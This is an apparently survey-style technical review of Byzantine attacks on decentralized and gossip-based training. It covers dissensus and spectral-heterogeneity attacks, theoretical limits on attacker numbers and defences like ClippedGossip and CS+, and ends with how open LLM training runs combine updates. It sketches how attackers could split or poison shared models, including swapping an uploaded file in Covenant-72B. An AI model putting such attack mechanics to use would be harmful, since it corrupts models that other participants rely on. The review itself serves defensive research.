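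If k equals m, all workers in the three-clique network are linked to one another. For any complete network with unit weights, μ2 is the number of honest workers, and b is the number of attackers, since every attacker is linked to every honest worker. The condition 2b < μ2 then requires more than two honest workers for each attacker, so attackers must make up less than a third of the network.

This limit was known long before decentralized learning. Gaucher and colleagues trace it to several works, the earliest being a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. Similarly, He and colleagues cite a 1986 paper by Fischer, Lynch and Merritt, and note that their own simulated-clique proof resembles the classical arguments.

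For training with a server, researchers usually assume only that most workers are honest. The three-clique argument does not apply there, because it requires attackers to send different messages to different neighbours, which a server prevents.

He and colleagues stress how few machines their attacker needs by comparison. In a dumbbell with two cliques of 100 machines each, the attacker is one machine out of 201, far below a third.

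### Networks that may tolerate more

A network does not necessarily fail when 2b reaches μ2. Gaucher and colleagues point out that their theorem only shows that, for every algorithm, there is some network on which it fails. Guarantees based on other properties of the graph might allow more attackers on particular networks. They compare this with a familiar mismatch in decentralized optimization without attackers, where the speed of the best algorithms depends on the spectral gap, but the proven minimum number of rounds depends on the network's diameter, the largest number of steps between any two workers.

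He and colleagues describe a network of this kind, with ten honest workers in two cliques joined by a single link, and two attackers that are not next to this bridge. μ2 is again too small for a guarantee based on μ2 and b to cover even one attacker. But neither μ2 nor b shows how close the attackers are to the bridge. Both bridge workers have only honest neighbours, so models can cross without interference. In a training experiment on this network, ClippedGossip brought the two cliques to consensus.

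The limit also depends on which machines the attackers control, because μ2 is computed on the honest subgraph. Gaucher and colleagues note that the same communication network may satisfy a condition if the attackers are well spread and violate it if an adversary picks their positions. In a dumbbell, the worst case is an attacker controlling a bridge worker, because then no honest path connects the cliques and μ2 is 0.

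One of the Two Worlds graphs in Gaucher and colleagues' experiments has 13 workers in each clique and k = 8, so its μ2 is 16. They write that no algorithm can succeed on it when b is greater than 8, but their own proof shows that none can succeed when b equals 8 either.

### Robust graphs

Older work on consensus counted neighbours and paths instead of eigenvalues. In 2013, LeBlanc and colleagues introduced r-robust graphs. A graph is r-robust if, for any two groups of workers with no member in common, at least one group contains a worker with r or more neighbours outside that group. (Gaucher and colleagues use the same term for an algorithm that passes their test, which is a different idea.)

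A clique of twenty is 10-robust because the smaller of any two groups has at most ten members, so each member has at least ten neighbours outside the group. A dumbbell is only 1-robust, however large its cliques are. If one group is the inner workers of A and the other is the inner workers of B, each worker's only neighbour outside its group is its clique's bridge worker.

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to language models that answer questions together by exchanging answers with their neighbours. Each model scores the answers it receives and may discard up to F of the lowest-scoring ones, where F is the largest number of unreliable neighbours that any reliable model can have. With unit weights, F plays the same role as b.

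Lee and colleagues require the network to be (F + 1)-robust. They use a lemma that removing up to k incoming links from each worker leaves an r-robust graph at least (r − k)-robust. The graph is therefore still 1-robust after the filter removes up to F links per worker, so messages from at least one worker can still reach all the others. Lee and colleagues conclude that the filter cannot split the reliable models into separate groups.

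That conclusion is too strong, because the remaining paths may run through attackers. The three-clique network with k = 1 and cliques of ten is 2-robust, as the condition requires for F = 1. But outside its clique, each worker in C1 receives messages from only one honest worker and one attacker. If the filter discards the honest message, the two honest cliques are connected only through the attackers.

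By the same lemma, a (2F + 1)-robust network would be safe from such a split. The honest workers would remain connected even if the filter removed F of each worker's links and each worker also ignored F attackers. The three-clique network is 2F-robust when its cliques are large, which is one short of the required 2F + 1.

### Counting separate paths

He and colleagues contrast their approach with conditions from a 2016 paper by Su and Vaidya and a 2018 paper by Sundaram and Gharesifard, in which workers combine models by a trimmed mean. In their account, if the whole network contains b attackers, every honest worker must have more than 2b neighbours, and the honest workers must stay connected after any b links are removed.

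The connectivity requirement is equivalent to requiring more paths between any two honest workers than there are attackers, with no two paths sharing a link. Elsewhere, He and colleagues describe the older results as counting paths that share no worker, which is stricter. For example, if five links connect two cliques and all end at the same worker in one of the cliques, five paths can cross without sharing a link, but they all pass through that worker.

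Both versions exclude the dumbbell if it contains any attackers, even if all of them are far from the bridge, because only one path connects the cliques. He et al. consider the requirements unrealistic for decentralized networks, since each honest worker would need an honest majority among its neighbours and the network would need many links.

The conditions, as He and colleagues word them, are also not enough to protect a network. The three-clique network with cliques of 13 and k = 8 has 13 attackers. Every honest worker has 28 neighbours, which is more than twice 13, and any two honest workers have at least 20 paths between them that avoid attackers and share no intermediate workers. The network meets every version of the conditions, but Gaucher and colleagues prove that no algorithm can pass their test on it. The original theorems probably require more than He and colleagues' summary suggests.

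He and colleagues add that path counts cannot easily account for link weights and do not show how many rounds the workers need. The spectral gap does both. Gaucher and colleagues suggest further work on how r-robust graphs relate to μ2, which is an open question.

The older research on consensus also set a harder task. All honest workers had to converge to a single value within the convex hull of their starting values, which is the set of weighted averages of those values with no negative weights. Gaucher and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Vaidya that repeated exchanges between neighbours cannot achieve this with fewer than (d + 2)f + 1 workers, where d is the number of parameters and f is the number of attackers. A model with a million parameters would need at least 1,000,003 workers to tolerate one attacker. Gaucher and colleagues' test requires only a smaller average distance from the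 correct value, so their limit does not depend on model size.

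## Training experiments without attackers

A network can split without any attacker. Many aggregation rules protect a worker by discarding models that look unusual, but at a bridge between two cliques, the unusual model may come from an honest worker in the other clique. He et al. (2022) tested this by training on dumbbell graphs in which every worker was honest. These runs are the control for experiments with attackers, because if a rule splits the network on its own, a split under attack is weak evidence that the attackers caused it.

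### Two good models with a bad average

In one test, twenty workers, arranged in a dumbbell of two ten-worker cliques, trained the image classifier VGG-11 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. All workers had identically distributed data, so neither clique needed the other to train a good model. He and colleagues then measured the accuracy of each clique's averaged model and of the average of all twenty models.

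With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the clique averages exceeded 80% accuracy, close to the result of plain gossip, but the global average stayed below 30%. Random guessing would give 10%. With ClippedGossip, the global average was at least as good as the clique averages. He and colleagues ran the test only once, but a gap of more than 50 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance.

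Good clique averages with a poor global average indicate that the cliques reached separate solutions. Because the cliques are the same size, the global average is the midpoint of the two clique averages, and its poor accuracy means that the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. The split reduced each clique's accuracy only slightly, but the network did not produce a shared model.

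The cliques separated even though the training algorithm starts all workers from the same parameters. A likely explanation is that random batches first push the cliques slightly apart. Once the distance between them exceeds the differences within each clique, the rule discards most of what crosses the bridge, so the cliques can keep drifting apart.

Zhu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, poor individual models with a good average, when each worker made only about 60 exchanges with random peers in 300 rounds. They describe the individual models as lying in a ring of high loss around a centre of low loss. In the dumbbell, loss is low at the two clique averages and high between them. The bridge carried models in every round, far more often than the links in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, but this did not help because the rules ignored most of what it carried.

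He and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with different data on different workers. With ClippedGossip, the global average was better than either clique average. They attribute this to the cliques' models lying close together in the same region of low loss. With the geometric median and the trimmed mean, the global average was again worse.

### Different digits in each clique

The second test used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The graph was the same, but workers in clique A had only the digits 0 to 4 and those in clique B had only 5 to 9. He and colleagues compare this setup to continents with many internal connections and a few undersea cables between them. The workers trained a small convolutional network for 900 rounds, and the reported accuracy is that of clique A's averaged model on all ten digits.

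The test included MOZI (later renamed UBAR), the defence by Guo and colleagues that checks received models on a worker's own data. When both cliques had all ten digits, every rule did well. When they had different digits, the geometric median, the trimmed mean and MOZI reached only about 50% accuracy. About half of the test images show digits from 0 to 4, so clique A could have reached this level alone. ClippedGossip learned as fast as plain gossip, which combined the knowledge of both cliques.

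He and colleagues give two causes. Models trained on other digits are outliers in clique A, and there are too few of them, because a bridge worker receives one model from B and nine from A, in addition to its own.

The effect of these numbers is easiest to see with the geometric median. Suppose the ten models from A are identical. Moving the result a distance t towards the model from B adds 10t to the total distance from A's models and subtracts only t from the distance to B's, so the median stays with A. Real models within a clique differ a little, so the model from B can shift the result slightly, but the shift does not grow with the distance between the cliques.

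The trimmed mean drops B's value for every parameter in which it is the highest or lowest. By default, He and colleagues set the amount of trimming according to the attacker weight, which was zero in this test. With no trimming, the trimmed mean is an ordinary mean and would have included B's models, so He and colleagues presumably used a higher setting.

MOZI first keeps the received models closest to the worker's own, then removes any that do worse than the worker's own model on a random sample of the worker's data. The setting used by He and colleagues keeps 99% of the neighbours' models in the first step. For a bridge worker with ten neighbours, that is 9.9 models, and rounding down to 9 would exclude the model from B. If that model survived the first step, the second would probably remove it, because it would do badly on A's digits.

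ClippedGossip limits the influence of B's model but does not remove it. With a clipping radius of 1 and a mixing weight of 1/11, B's model can still move the bridge worker by up to 0.09 in every round, and an attacker could move it just as far.

### How much a rule can ignore

Wu, Chen and Ling (2022), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Robust Aggregation Rules*, give a condition under which a rule keeps honest workers together. They compare the rule's result with a weighted average of the worker's own model and those of its honest neighbours. The rule's error may be at most ρ times the distance from this average to the furthest of those models. With N honest workers and symmetric weights, their condition is

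ρ < (1 − (1 − γ)²) / (8√N)

For the dumbbell of twenty, the right-hand side is about 0.00085. If the workers in each clique agree, a bridge worker that ignores the other clique has a ρ of 0.1, more than a hundred times the limit. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so exceeding the limit does not prove that a network will split. But to meet the condition, a rule must be far more accurate on a dumbbell than on a well-connected graph, where γ is larger.

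Gaucher and colleagues object to robustly averaging the neighbours' parameters because this gives a biased estimate of the network's average when the graph is sparse and workers hold different data. In their framework, which includes ClippedGossip, the aggregation rule instead approximates the weighted sum of the differences between a worker's model and those of its neighbours. The error allowed in this approximation grows with b, the attacker weight that the rule must withstand. At b = 0 the error must be zero, so the rule has to match plain gossip.

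Setting b above zero has a drawback even when there are no attackers. With unit weights, the bridge of a dumbbell graph has weight 1, so a rule designed for b = 1 may be allowed to ignore it entirely. Such a rule can meet Gaucher and colleagues' definition of robustness and still leave the two honest cliques in disagreement, because their guarantee of convergence also requires a large enough μ2.

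### Bucketing and an extra link

He et al. tried two remedies in the digit test. In bucketing, a worker randomly groups the models into pairs, averages each pair and applies its aggregation rule to the averages. A bridge worker has eleven models, including its own, so it gets five pairs and one model left over. B's model is paired with one from A in ten cases out of eleven, which halves its distance from clique A. B's model then affects one of the rule's six inputs, instead of one of eleven.

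The other remedy was to add a second, randomly placed link between the cliques. This raised the spectral gap from 0.0154 to 0.0286, so under plain gossip a disagreement between the cliques would halve in about 24 rounds instead of 45.

| Rule | No remedy | Bucketing | Extra link | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | About 50% | Gained 1% | About 50% | Above 50% |
| Trimmed mean | About 50% | Above 50%, behind ClippedGossip | About 50% | Above 50% |
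| MOZI | About 50% | Almost unchanged | About 50% | Above 50% |
| ClippedGossip | Similar to plain gossip | Ahead of the trimmed mean | Learned faster | Above 50% |

Bucketing alone clearly helped only the trimmed mean. The geometric median gained 1%, which could be noise in a single run. A small gain would be expected, because if five of the six inputs still come from A alone, the median stays close to them.

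The extra link sped up plain gossip and ClippedGossip but did not help the other three rules. A new link between the cliques could join any of 99 other pairs of workers, and 81 of those pairs include neither of the original bridge workers. In those cases, each of the four bridge workers still receives only one model from the other clique. The spectral gap describes plain gossip, so it overstates how fast the cliques learn from each other when a rule discards the models that cross between them.

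He and colleagues write in the caption to their plots that an added link improves performance significantly, but in their text they limit this to plain gossip and ClippedGossip when the link is the only remedy. With both remedies, every rule exceeded 50%, so at least some knowledge of the other digits reached clique A. He and colleagues do not explain why the geometric median and MOZI needed both.

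### Later tests

Wu and colleagues show that two groups can stay split even when many links connect them. In their example, six honest workers form two groups of three, and each worker is linked to every other worker except one in the opposite group. Each group starts at the value that minimizes its own loss, so gradient steps don't move it. Each worker receives two values from its own group and two from the other. Counting its own value, three of the five values are its group's, so the coordinate-wise median never moves. Plain gossip with equal weights would remove 80% of the disagreement in one round. Because the loss is convex, comparing the global average with the groups' averages would not reveal this split.

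They also trained a simple linear classifier on MNIST in a graph with ten honest workers in two groups. They measured the mean accuracy of the individual workers, first with identically distributed data and then with only one digit per worker. The table of results without an attack includes ClippedGossip, which Wu and colleagues call by its earlier name, self-centred clipping, and Krum, which selects the single model closest to its nearest neighbours. Similarity reweighting weights models by their similarity.

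| Rule | Accuracy, identical data | Accuracy, one digit per worker | Consensus distance, one digit per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 90.24% | 10.00% | Above 0.1 |
| Plain gossip | 91.71% | 91.73% | Below 0.00001 |
| ClippedGossip | 91.70% | 91.73% | Below 0.00001 |
| Trimmed mean | 91.70% | 91.72% | Below 0.00001 |
| Geometric median | 91.67% | 89.29% | Below 0.00001 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 91.49% | 77.60% | Below 0.00001 |
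| Krum | 90.72% | 17.45% | Below 0.00001 |
| Similarity reweighting | 76.42% | 10.34% | Above 0.1 |

The results confirm that some defences lose information from honest workers when the workers' data differ, but disagreement between workers does not explain most of the poor results. With Krum and the coordinate-wise median, the workers agreed almost completely on a model that performed badly. Among the defences in the table, only similarity reweighting left the workers' models far apart, and their accuracy was barely better than that of workers that did not communicate.

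The trimmed mean did much better than in He and colleagues' digit test, possibly because Wu and colleagues set the amount of trimming by the number of attackers, so a run without attackers would have no trimming. The graph also had more links between its groups than a dumbbell graph has.

A rule can cause errors without discarding anything. If every worker takes an unweighted mean of its own model and its neighbours', workers with more links have more influence on the result. In the earlier example of three workers in a row with values 0, 0 and 9, the network would converge to 2.57 instead of the true mean of 3. Wu and colleagues tested this effect on a less regular graph, again with one digit per worker and no attack. ClippedGossip, which uses symmetric weights, reached 90.19%, while a version of clipping without symmetric weights reached 89.26%.

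Sparse links can also be a problem for plain averaging. In *Impact of network topology on the performance of Decentralized Federated Learning*, Palmieri, Boldrini and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 workers in four communities of 25, with no attackers and no robust rule. Any two workers in different communities had a 1% chance of being linked, so a worker had on average 0.75 links outside its community, compared with at least 12 inside. Knowledge of image classes that only some workers held spread very poorly between communities. In He and colleagues' digit test, however, plain gossip spread such knowledge across a single bridge. One difference is that He and colleagues' workers exchanged models after every batch, whereas Palmieri and colleagues' workers trained for several passes over their own data between exchanges, which gave the communities' models more time to diverge.

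## Training experiments with a growing number of attackers

ClippedGossip kept the two cliques of a dumbbell graph together when every worker was honest, so if the cliques separate once attackers join, the attackers are the likely cause. He et al. tested whether this happens under the dissensus attack, using a variant of the dumbbell with eleven honest workers and zero, one, two or three attackers. The workers trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 1,500 rounds, and the attack strength ε was 1.5.

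### From no attackers to three

Adding machines to a network usually changes the weights of the existing links, and therefore the speed of gossip. He et al. weighted the attackers' links so that the spectral gap γ of the honest subgraph stayed the same in all runs. They also kept the heterogeneity ζ² fixed, so only the attacker weight changed. With f attackers, δ_max could be as high as f/(f + 3).

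| Attackers | Share of all workers | Highest δ_max | Largest push per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 1 | 8% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 15% | 40% | 0.40 |
| 3 | 21% | 50% | 0.50 |

The last column shows the furthest attackers can move an honest worker's model in one round at the default clipping radius of 1. Because the weights between honest workers stay the same, any weight the attackers gain is taken from the weight an honest worker gives its own model.

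Accuracy fell as the attacker weight rose. He and colleagues call the drop significant, but they show it only as curves.

The attacker weight matters here because clipping stops attackers from making up for a low weight by sending a more distant message. Their push on worker i is ε|P_i| if their message lies within the clipping radius τ of the worker's model, and δ_i τ if it lies further away. Adding attackers raises the limit δ_i τ. Clipping also limits the honest pull across the bridge to τ times the bridge's mixing weight. Once the cliques are further apart than τ, attackers next to a bridge worker can overcome this pull if their total weight exceeds the bridge's.

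He and colleagues present the test as support for their guarantee that the remaining error grows in proportion to δ_max ζ²/γ². A fall in accuracy is consistent with this formula, but also with any other in which attackers do harm. The guarantee also requires δ_max to be at most of the order of γ². They report a γ of 0.043 for a dumbbell with two cliques of five. If the variant with eleven workers is similar, γ² is about 0.002, while a single attacker already has a weight of up to 0.25.

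The runs with attackers probably also exceed the limit that Gaucher and colleagues proved, 2b < μ2. In terms of mixing weights, this limit is roughly δ_max < γ/2, or about 2% for the same dumbbell. The test therefore gives some idea of how ClippedGossip fails far outside the range these guarantees cover, but little information about how quickly damage grows within that range.

The test used only one defence and one attack, so it cannot show whether another defence would have lost less accuracy or whether a cruder attack with the same weight would have done as much harm.

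### Why the global average fell below the clique averages

At high attacker weights, the average of all honest workers' models was less accurate than the averages within the cliques. He and colleagues conclude that the cliques were "essentially disconnected" and were converging to different local minima or stationary points.

As in the tests without attackers, the reversal is good evidence that the cliques' models had become incompatible, provided that the global average is a mixture of the two clique averages, which may not be exactly true. The paper describes the attackers as joining a worker in clique A and its mirror image in clique B, which implies a symmetric graph. With eleven workers, a symmetric graph needs one worker between the cliques. That worker's model would count towards the global average but not towards either clique average, so if the attack badly distorted it, the global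 average could perform worse even if the cliques were still compatible.

Disconnection alone may also not be enough to explain the result. McMahan and colleagues and Frankle and colleagues found that small digit-recognition networks that started from the same parameters could still be averaged after training separately. He and colleagues' workers also trained a small network on digits. With ε = 1.5, however, the attack both cuts a worker off from its neighbours and pushes it away from them in every round, which could have driven the cliques further apart than separate training would. A run with the bridge removed and no attackers would help distinguish the two explanations.

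It is also unclear whether the cliques' models were near local minima. Attackers that keep pushing can hold a model at a point where their push balances the gradient steps, even if the loss still has a slope there. The accuracies alone are not enough to tell such a point from a true minimum.

He and colleagues also tried the geometric median and the trimmed mean on the dumbbell whose two attackers are away from the bridge. ClippedGossip brought the cliques to consensus, but these two rules did not. They also fail to do so without attackers, so the result is weak evidence about the attack.

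### A ring with more attackers than honest workers

In another test, He and colleagues connected five honest workers in a ring and gave each of them two attackers as neighbours. Each honest worker therefore had three honest models out of five, counting its own. They then added an eleventh attacker next to one of the workers, which left that worker with three honest models out of six, no longer a majority. All honest workers had identically distributed data, and training lasted 900 rounds.

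With ten attackers, the trimmed mean and the geometric median sometimes withstood the attacks, which included dissensus at ε = 1.5. With eleven attackers, both rules always failed, and the damage spread to the whole network. ClippedGossip withstood the attacks in both cases.

Attackers can control the geometric median once they are as numerous as the honest participants. The rule picks the point with the smallest sum of distances to the submitted models. If three attackers send the same model, moving a small distance away from it adds three times that distance to the sum. The same move brings the point closer to the three honest models, which reduces the sum by at most the same amount, and by less if those models are not all in the same direction. The rule therefore picks the attackers' model, wherever that model is.

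The trimmed mean has a similar problem. To be sure of removing three attackers' values when they are all high or all low, it would have to drop the three highest and three lowest of six values, which leaves nothing to average. If it drops fewer, the attackers can influence the result.

The damage can spread because the captured worker sends its bad model to its two honest neighbours. Each neighbour then receives three bad models, two from attackers and one from the captured worker, and has only two good ones, including its own.

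ClippedGossip does not need an honest majority because each honest worker starts from its own model, the only one it can trust. He and colleagues set the clipping radius to 0.1 in this test. If the three attackers hold half the weight at the worker that lacks an honest majority, they can move that worker's model by at most 0.05 per round. The worker's own gradient steps can correct an error of that size because its data are as good as any other worker's.

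For the same reason, the ring is an easy test for a cautious rule. A worker that ignored all its neighbours would also have passed. The clipping radius was only a tenth of the default, so ClippedGossip was closer to training alone than in the dumbbell tests. The result shows that workers can protect their models from a local majority of attackers by trusting their own models, but not that the honest workers still learned from each other.

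He and colleagues write that the choice of radius makes little difference. They base this on dumbbell runs with radii from 0.1 to 10, in which the attackers used ALIE, corrupted training labels or flipped bits. The comparison left out dissensus, although the largest possible push from that attack is proportional to the radius.

### Up to eleven attacking neighbours each

Gaucher and colleagues compared several attacks and defences in the same network. For MNIST, they used a Two Worlds graph with 13 honest workers in each clique and k = 8. Every honest worker had 20 honest neighbours, and the number of attacking neighbours ranged from 1 to 11. The workers held the ten digits in random, uneven proportions and trained for 300 rounds.

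The four defences were ClippedGossip, IOS, GTS and CS+. ClippedGossip this time used a clipping radius that each worker adapts to its neighbours' distances. IOS, by Wu and colleagues, repeatedly discards outlying models. With links of weight 1, GTS drops the b largest differences between a worker's model and its neighbours' models, then adds up the rest. CS+ keeps all the differences but clips them to the length of the 2b-th largest.

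Spectral Heterogeneity, which targets the network's weakest cut, damaged ClippedGossip, IOS and GTS more than dissensus or ALIE did. CS+ was highly resilient. Gaucher and colleagues conclude that some defences fail with fewer attackers than the proven limit allows.

A simplified case suggests why CS+ outlasted GTS. Suppose the workers within each clique agree, the two cliques are a distance D apart, and every worker has four attackers as neighbours. Each worker receives eight honest models from the other clique, all at distance D from its own. The four attackers send models that differ from the worker's own in the opposite direction, by slightly less than D. GTS drops the four largest differences, which all come from honest workers. The four remaining honest differences and the four hostile ones nearly cancel, so the cliques hardly move towards each other.

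CS+ with b = 4 clips to the eighth-largest difference, which is D. All eight honest differences keep their full length, and the attackers can cancel only half the sum of these differences, so the cliques keep moving closer together.

This advantage has a limit. With b = 5, CS+ sets its clipping radius to the tenth-largest difference. If the cliques agree internally and no attacker sends a distant model, only eight differences are above zero, so the radius is zero and the exchange between cliques stops. In real training, workers in the same clique differ slightly, so the radius would be small and the exchange very slow, even if the attackers did nothing.

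Training on uneven data keeps creating differences within the cliques, and the dissensus attack wastes part of its push on those differences. This may explain why it did less damage than Spectral Heterogeneity, even though the attackers adjusted the length of their messages to each defence.

### Higher loss without more errors

The main MNIST plots show training loss. In a second experiment, on CIFAR-10, Gaucher and colleagues used 16 honest workers in two cliques of eight, with k = 6, and trained for 5,000 rounds. They report both loss and accuracy for this experiment because changes in training loss did not always affect test accuracy, especially under dissensus and Spectral Heterogeneity.

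A model can become much less certain without making more errors. If the probability it gives to an image's correct class falls from 99% to 60%, the usual training loss for that image rises from 0.01 to 0.51, but the model still classifies it correctly. Higher loss under attack therefore does not by itself show that the models have become less useful.

Good accuracy does not rule out a split either, as the dumbbell tests without attackers showed. Gaucher and colleagues report loss and accuracy, but not the comparison between global and clique averages that revealed the split in those tests.

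For two of the tests, their paper also gives one number of attackers in the text and another in the table of settings. This matters because Gaucher and colleagues' guarantee for CS+ requires 4b < μ2.

| Test | Honest workers | μ2 | b in the text | b in the settings table | Highest b that the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Two Worlds | 26 | 16 | Varied | 1 to 11 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, Two Worlds | 16 | 12 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
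| MNIST, random graphs | 20 | Up to 20 | 4 | 3 | 4 at most |

The CIFAR-10 test would be well within the guarantee for CS+ if each worker had one attacking neighbour. With three, 4b equals μ2 and the guarantee no longer holds. The result would then be stronger evidence for CS+, because the rule would have worked where the proof doesn't apply.

In the tests on random graphs, Gaucher and colleagues fixed the number of attackers beside each honest worker and varied the probability of a link between any two honest workers from about 25% to 100%. They plotted loss and accuracy against μ2. With four attacking neighbours, no guarantee based on μ2 and b can hold unless μ2 is above 8, and the guarantee for CS+ needs a μ2 above 16. With three, these thresholds are 6 and 12. The number of training rounds is also uncertain, since the caption gives 200 and the table 300.

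### Dissensus in other studies

Few studies have used the attack as a benchmark. *Unified Breakdown Analysis* calls it the only earlier attack designed for decentralized optimization. *Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024), a preprint by the same three researchers, tested it alongside an early version of Spectral Heterogeneity and an attack that pushes every worker in one fixed direction. The tests used a fully connected network of 20 workers and varied the share of attackers. An appendix adds tests on a modified version of a torus, a grid whose opposite edges are joined. The attackers kept their messages just below the trimming threshold against defences that trim, but made them arbitrarily long against clipping, which would shorten them anyway.

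*Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?* (2023) tried to measure how much an attacker gains by sending different messages to different workers. Dissensus was the only attack at the time that did this, but it could not be used to compare decentralized training with server-based training, where workers never disagree. The study therefore used a simple attack of its own, with eight honest workers, one attacker and plain averaging. When the attacker sent each worker in a fully connected network a different update, the workers' models were less accurate than the shared model in server-based training. They were still less accurate with robust aggregation. Although the attack was not dissensus, this supports the earlier conclusion that a fully connected network is less safe than one with a server.

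*Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) provides a more recent benchmark. In its method, RPEL, each worker requests models from a new random set of peers in every round, so the network has no permanent bridge for attackers to occupy. Attackers also cannot send a model to every worker in every round, because workers accept only the models they request. Each worker averages each model with its nearest neighbours, then takes a trimmed mean of the results.

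In one MNIST test, 10 of 100 workers were attackers, and every honest worker requested 15 models per round. On average, 1.5 of these came from attackers, and in about 18% of cases none did. Over 200 rounds, though, an unlucky worker might get as many as 7 of its 16 models, counting its own, from attackers in a single round. In a second test, 6 of 30 workers were attackers, and RPEL reached very high accuracy in both tests. On CIFAR-10, with 3 attackers among 20 workers and six requests per round, it reached close to 75% accuracy after 2,000 rounds.

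These results are for ALIE, Fall of Empires and sign flipping, in which attackers reverse the sign of an update. El Mrini and colleagues used dissensus only against defences on fixed graphs. They generated random connected graphs with as many links as RPEL uses and measured the accuracy of the average worker and the worst one. For the same amount of communication, RPEL was much more robust, especially when workers received few models, and its worst worker was consistently more accurate.

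This does not show how well RPEL would resist dissensus. In that setup, attackers see which honest models a worker has drawn before they reply, so they could calculate the pull of those models and oppose it. A worker that draws no attackers in the next round would move freely again. This should weaken the attack, but a test would have to confirm it.

Random requests also require that each worker can reach every other about equally easily. El Mrini and colleagues acknowledge that fixed-graph methods are better suited to networks where this is not possible. Their method would therefore not help two groups of machines that can communicate only through a few links.

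Their largest training run had 100 workers. They also simulated the random draws for 100,000 workers, but consider training experiments with tens of thousands of workers too expensive. Every training test that included the dissensus attack used small networks and small images, so these tests don't show how the attack would affect the training of a large model.

### The positions of the attackers

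In the main test by He and colleagues, a single attacker with a weight of 50% would have had the same effect on an honest worker as three attackers with a combined weight of 50%. The first attacker raised δ_max by 25 percentage points, but the third raised it by only 10. Plotting accuracy against the number of attackers would therefore misrepresent how quickly damage grows.

The positions of attackers also matter. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, point out that tests of ClippedGossip and CS+ have placed attackers at random or wherever suited the experiment. In their own tests, 50 workers, 5 of them attackers, trained on MNIST for 30 rounds with plain averaging and identically distributed data. Every attacker added the same fixed perturbation to its model, so this was not a dissensus attack.

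The table gives the average loss of accuracy among honest workers, in percentage points, for two of the six kinds of network. One is a ring of 10 cliques of 5 workers, with a single link between neighbouring cliques. The other has a well-connected core of 10 workers and a sparse periphery of 40. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals over 5 runs.

| Choice of attackers | Ring of cliques | Core and periphery |
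|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.2 ± 1.0 | 13.1 ± 3.7 |
| Workers on the most shortest paths | 18.4 ± 2.4 | 19.8 ± 0.9 |
| Workers with the best-connected neighbours | 14.3 ± 4.5 | 18.8 ± 0.9 |
| Optimized for total influence | 21.2 ± 1.1 | 20.8 ± 0.9 |

In the ring of cliques, the workers that lie on the largest number of shortest paths are those at the ends of the bridges. Choosing them as attackers did hardly more damage than choosing attackers at random. Attackers who all push in one direction, as they did here, should spread out to reach as many workers as possible. The ends of a bridge are more useful for a dissensus attack, which aims to stop the exchange between groups.

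The attackers in this study also took over existing workers, whereas He and colleagues usually added theirs to an honest network. In the ring of cliques, taking over workers at the ends of two different bridges is enough to split the honest workers into separate groups. Because every group had identical data, such a split would barely affect accuracy, so the test could not have measured this harm.

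Gabrielli and Tolomei's repeated runs also give a rough idea of how reliable a single run is. Their interval of ±4.5 points in the ring of cliques corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.6 points between runs, even though the network and the choice of attackers were the same each time. He et al. and Gaucher et al. ran each training test only once, so differences of a few points between two of their curves could be due to chance. A consistent trend across eleven attacker counts, as in the Two Worlds test on MNIST, is more reliable than any single point in it.

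## Deployed networks and the assumptions of the attack

Every dissensus attack described so far was a researcher's own experiment. A search of the preprint server arXiv for the attack's name returned three papers, none of which describes an attack on a live training run. The search did not cover news reports or the wider web, so it is only weak evidence that nobody has tried the attack in practice. The best-documented large public runs do not use gossip averaging to combine updates, which is better evidence.

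### How large runs combine updates

Covenant-72B is a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who needed no approval to join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training as the largest run of its kind. All participants start each round with the same model. Each one trains for 30 steps, compresses the resulting change in its parameters, known as a pseudo-gradient, and uploads it to cloud storage that all the others can read. A validator, a machine that scores the uploads, selects at most 20 of them. Every participant then downloads the same selected files, averages them with equal weights and applies the result, so all of them finish the round with the same model.

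A dissensus attack cannot work here, just as it cannot work with a server. An attacker uploads one file for everyone, and all honest workers hold the same model, so there is no pull between honest workers' models for the attack to reverse. Attackers could still try to damage the shared model.

An attacker might try to replace its uploaded file while others were still downloading it. Participants who received different versions would then finish with different models, and later rounds would not remove the differences, because the method averages only the pseudo-gradients. The scoring system, Gauntlet, makes this harder. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) explains that Gauntlet ignores uploads outside a short time window. It also compares a few parameters of each participant's model with the validator's copy. This comparison would show that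 the models differed, but it would lower the score of the worker that had received the wrong file, not the attacker's.

INTELLECT-1, an earlier run with 10 billion parameters and up to 14 participating sites, used an all-reduce, a joint calculation that gives every machine the same average. In a common version, machines arranged in a ring pass partial sums to one another, so a dishonest machine could alter what it passes on and leave the others with different results. However, Lidin and colleagues note that INTELLECT-1 admitted only approved participants. Psyche Consilience, a run with 40 billion parameters, also admitted only approved participants.

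*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) gives outside workers even less influence over the averaging. It used reinforcement learning to train a model with 32 billion parameters. The outside workers generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, while trusted machines checked the answers and computed every update. Relay servers sent the new model to the workers, who compared its checksum, a short code computed from the file, with the one published by the training machines. Jaghouar and colleagues considered letting workers pass the model to one another, but decided against it because it would add complexity and security risks. Since outside workers never send models, they cannot carry out a dissensus attack.

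### Gossip methods for language models

Several recent proposals would use gossip in this kind of training, mainly because an all-reduce has to wait for the slowest connection. In NoLoCo, by Kolehmainen, Blagoev and colleagues (2025), each worker averages with a new random partner after every 50 training steps. On 32 processors with connections limited to 100 megabits per second, a training step averaged 15 seconds, compared with 62 seconds for DiLoCo, a widely used method that averages over all workers. The largest model had 6.8 billion parameters. The tests ran on computing clusters with artificially slowed connections, not on an open network.

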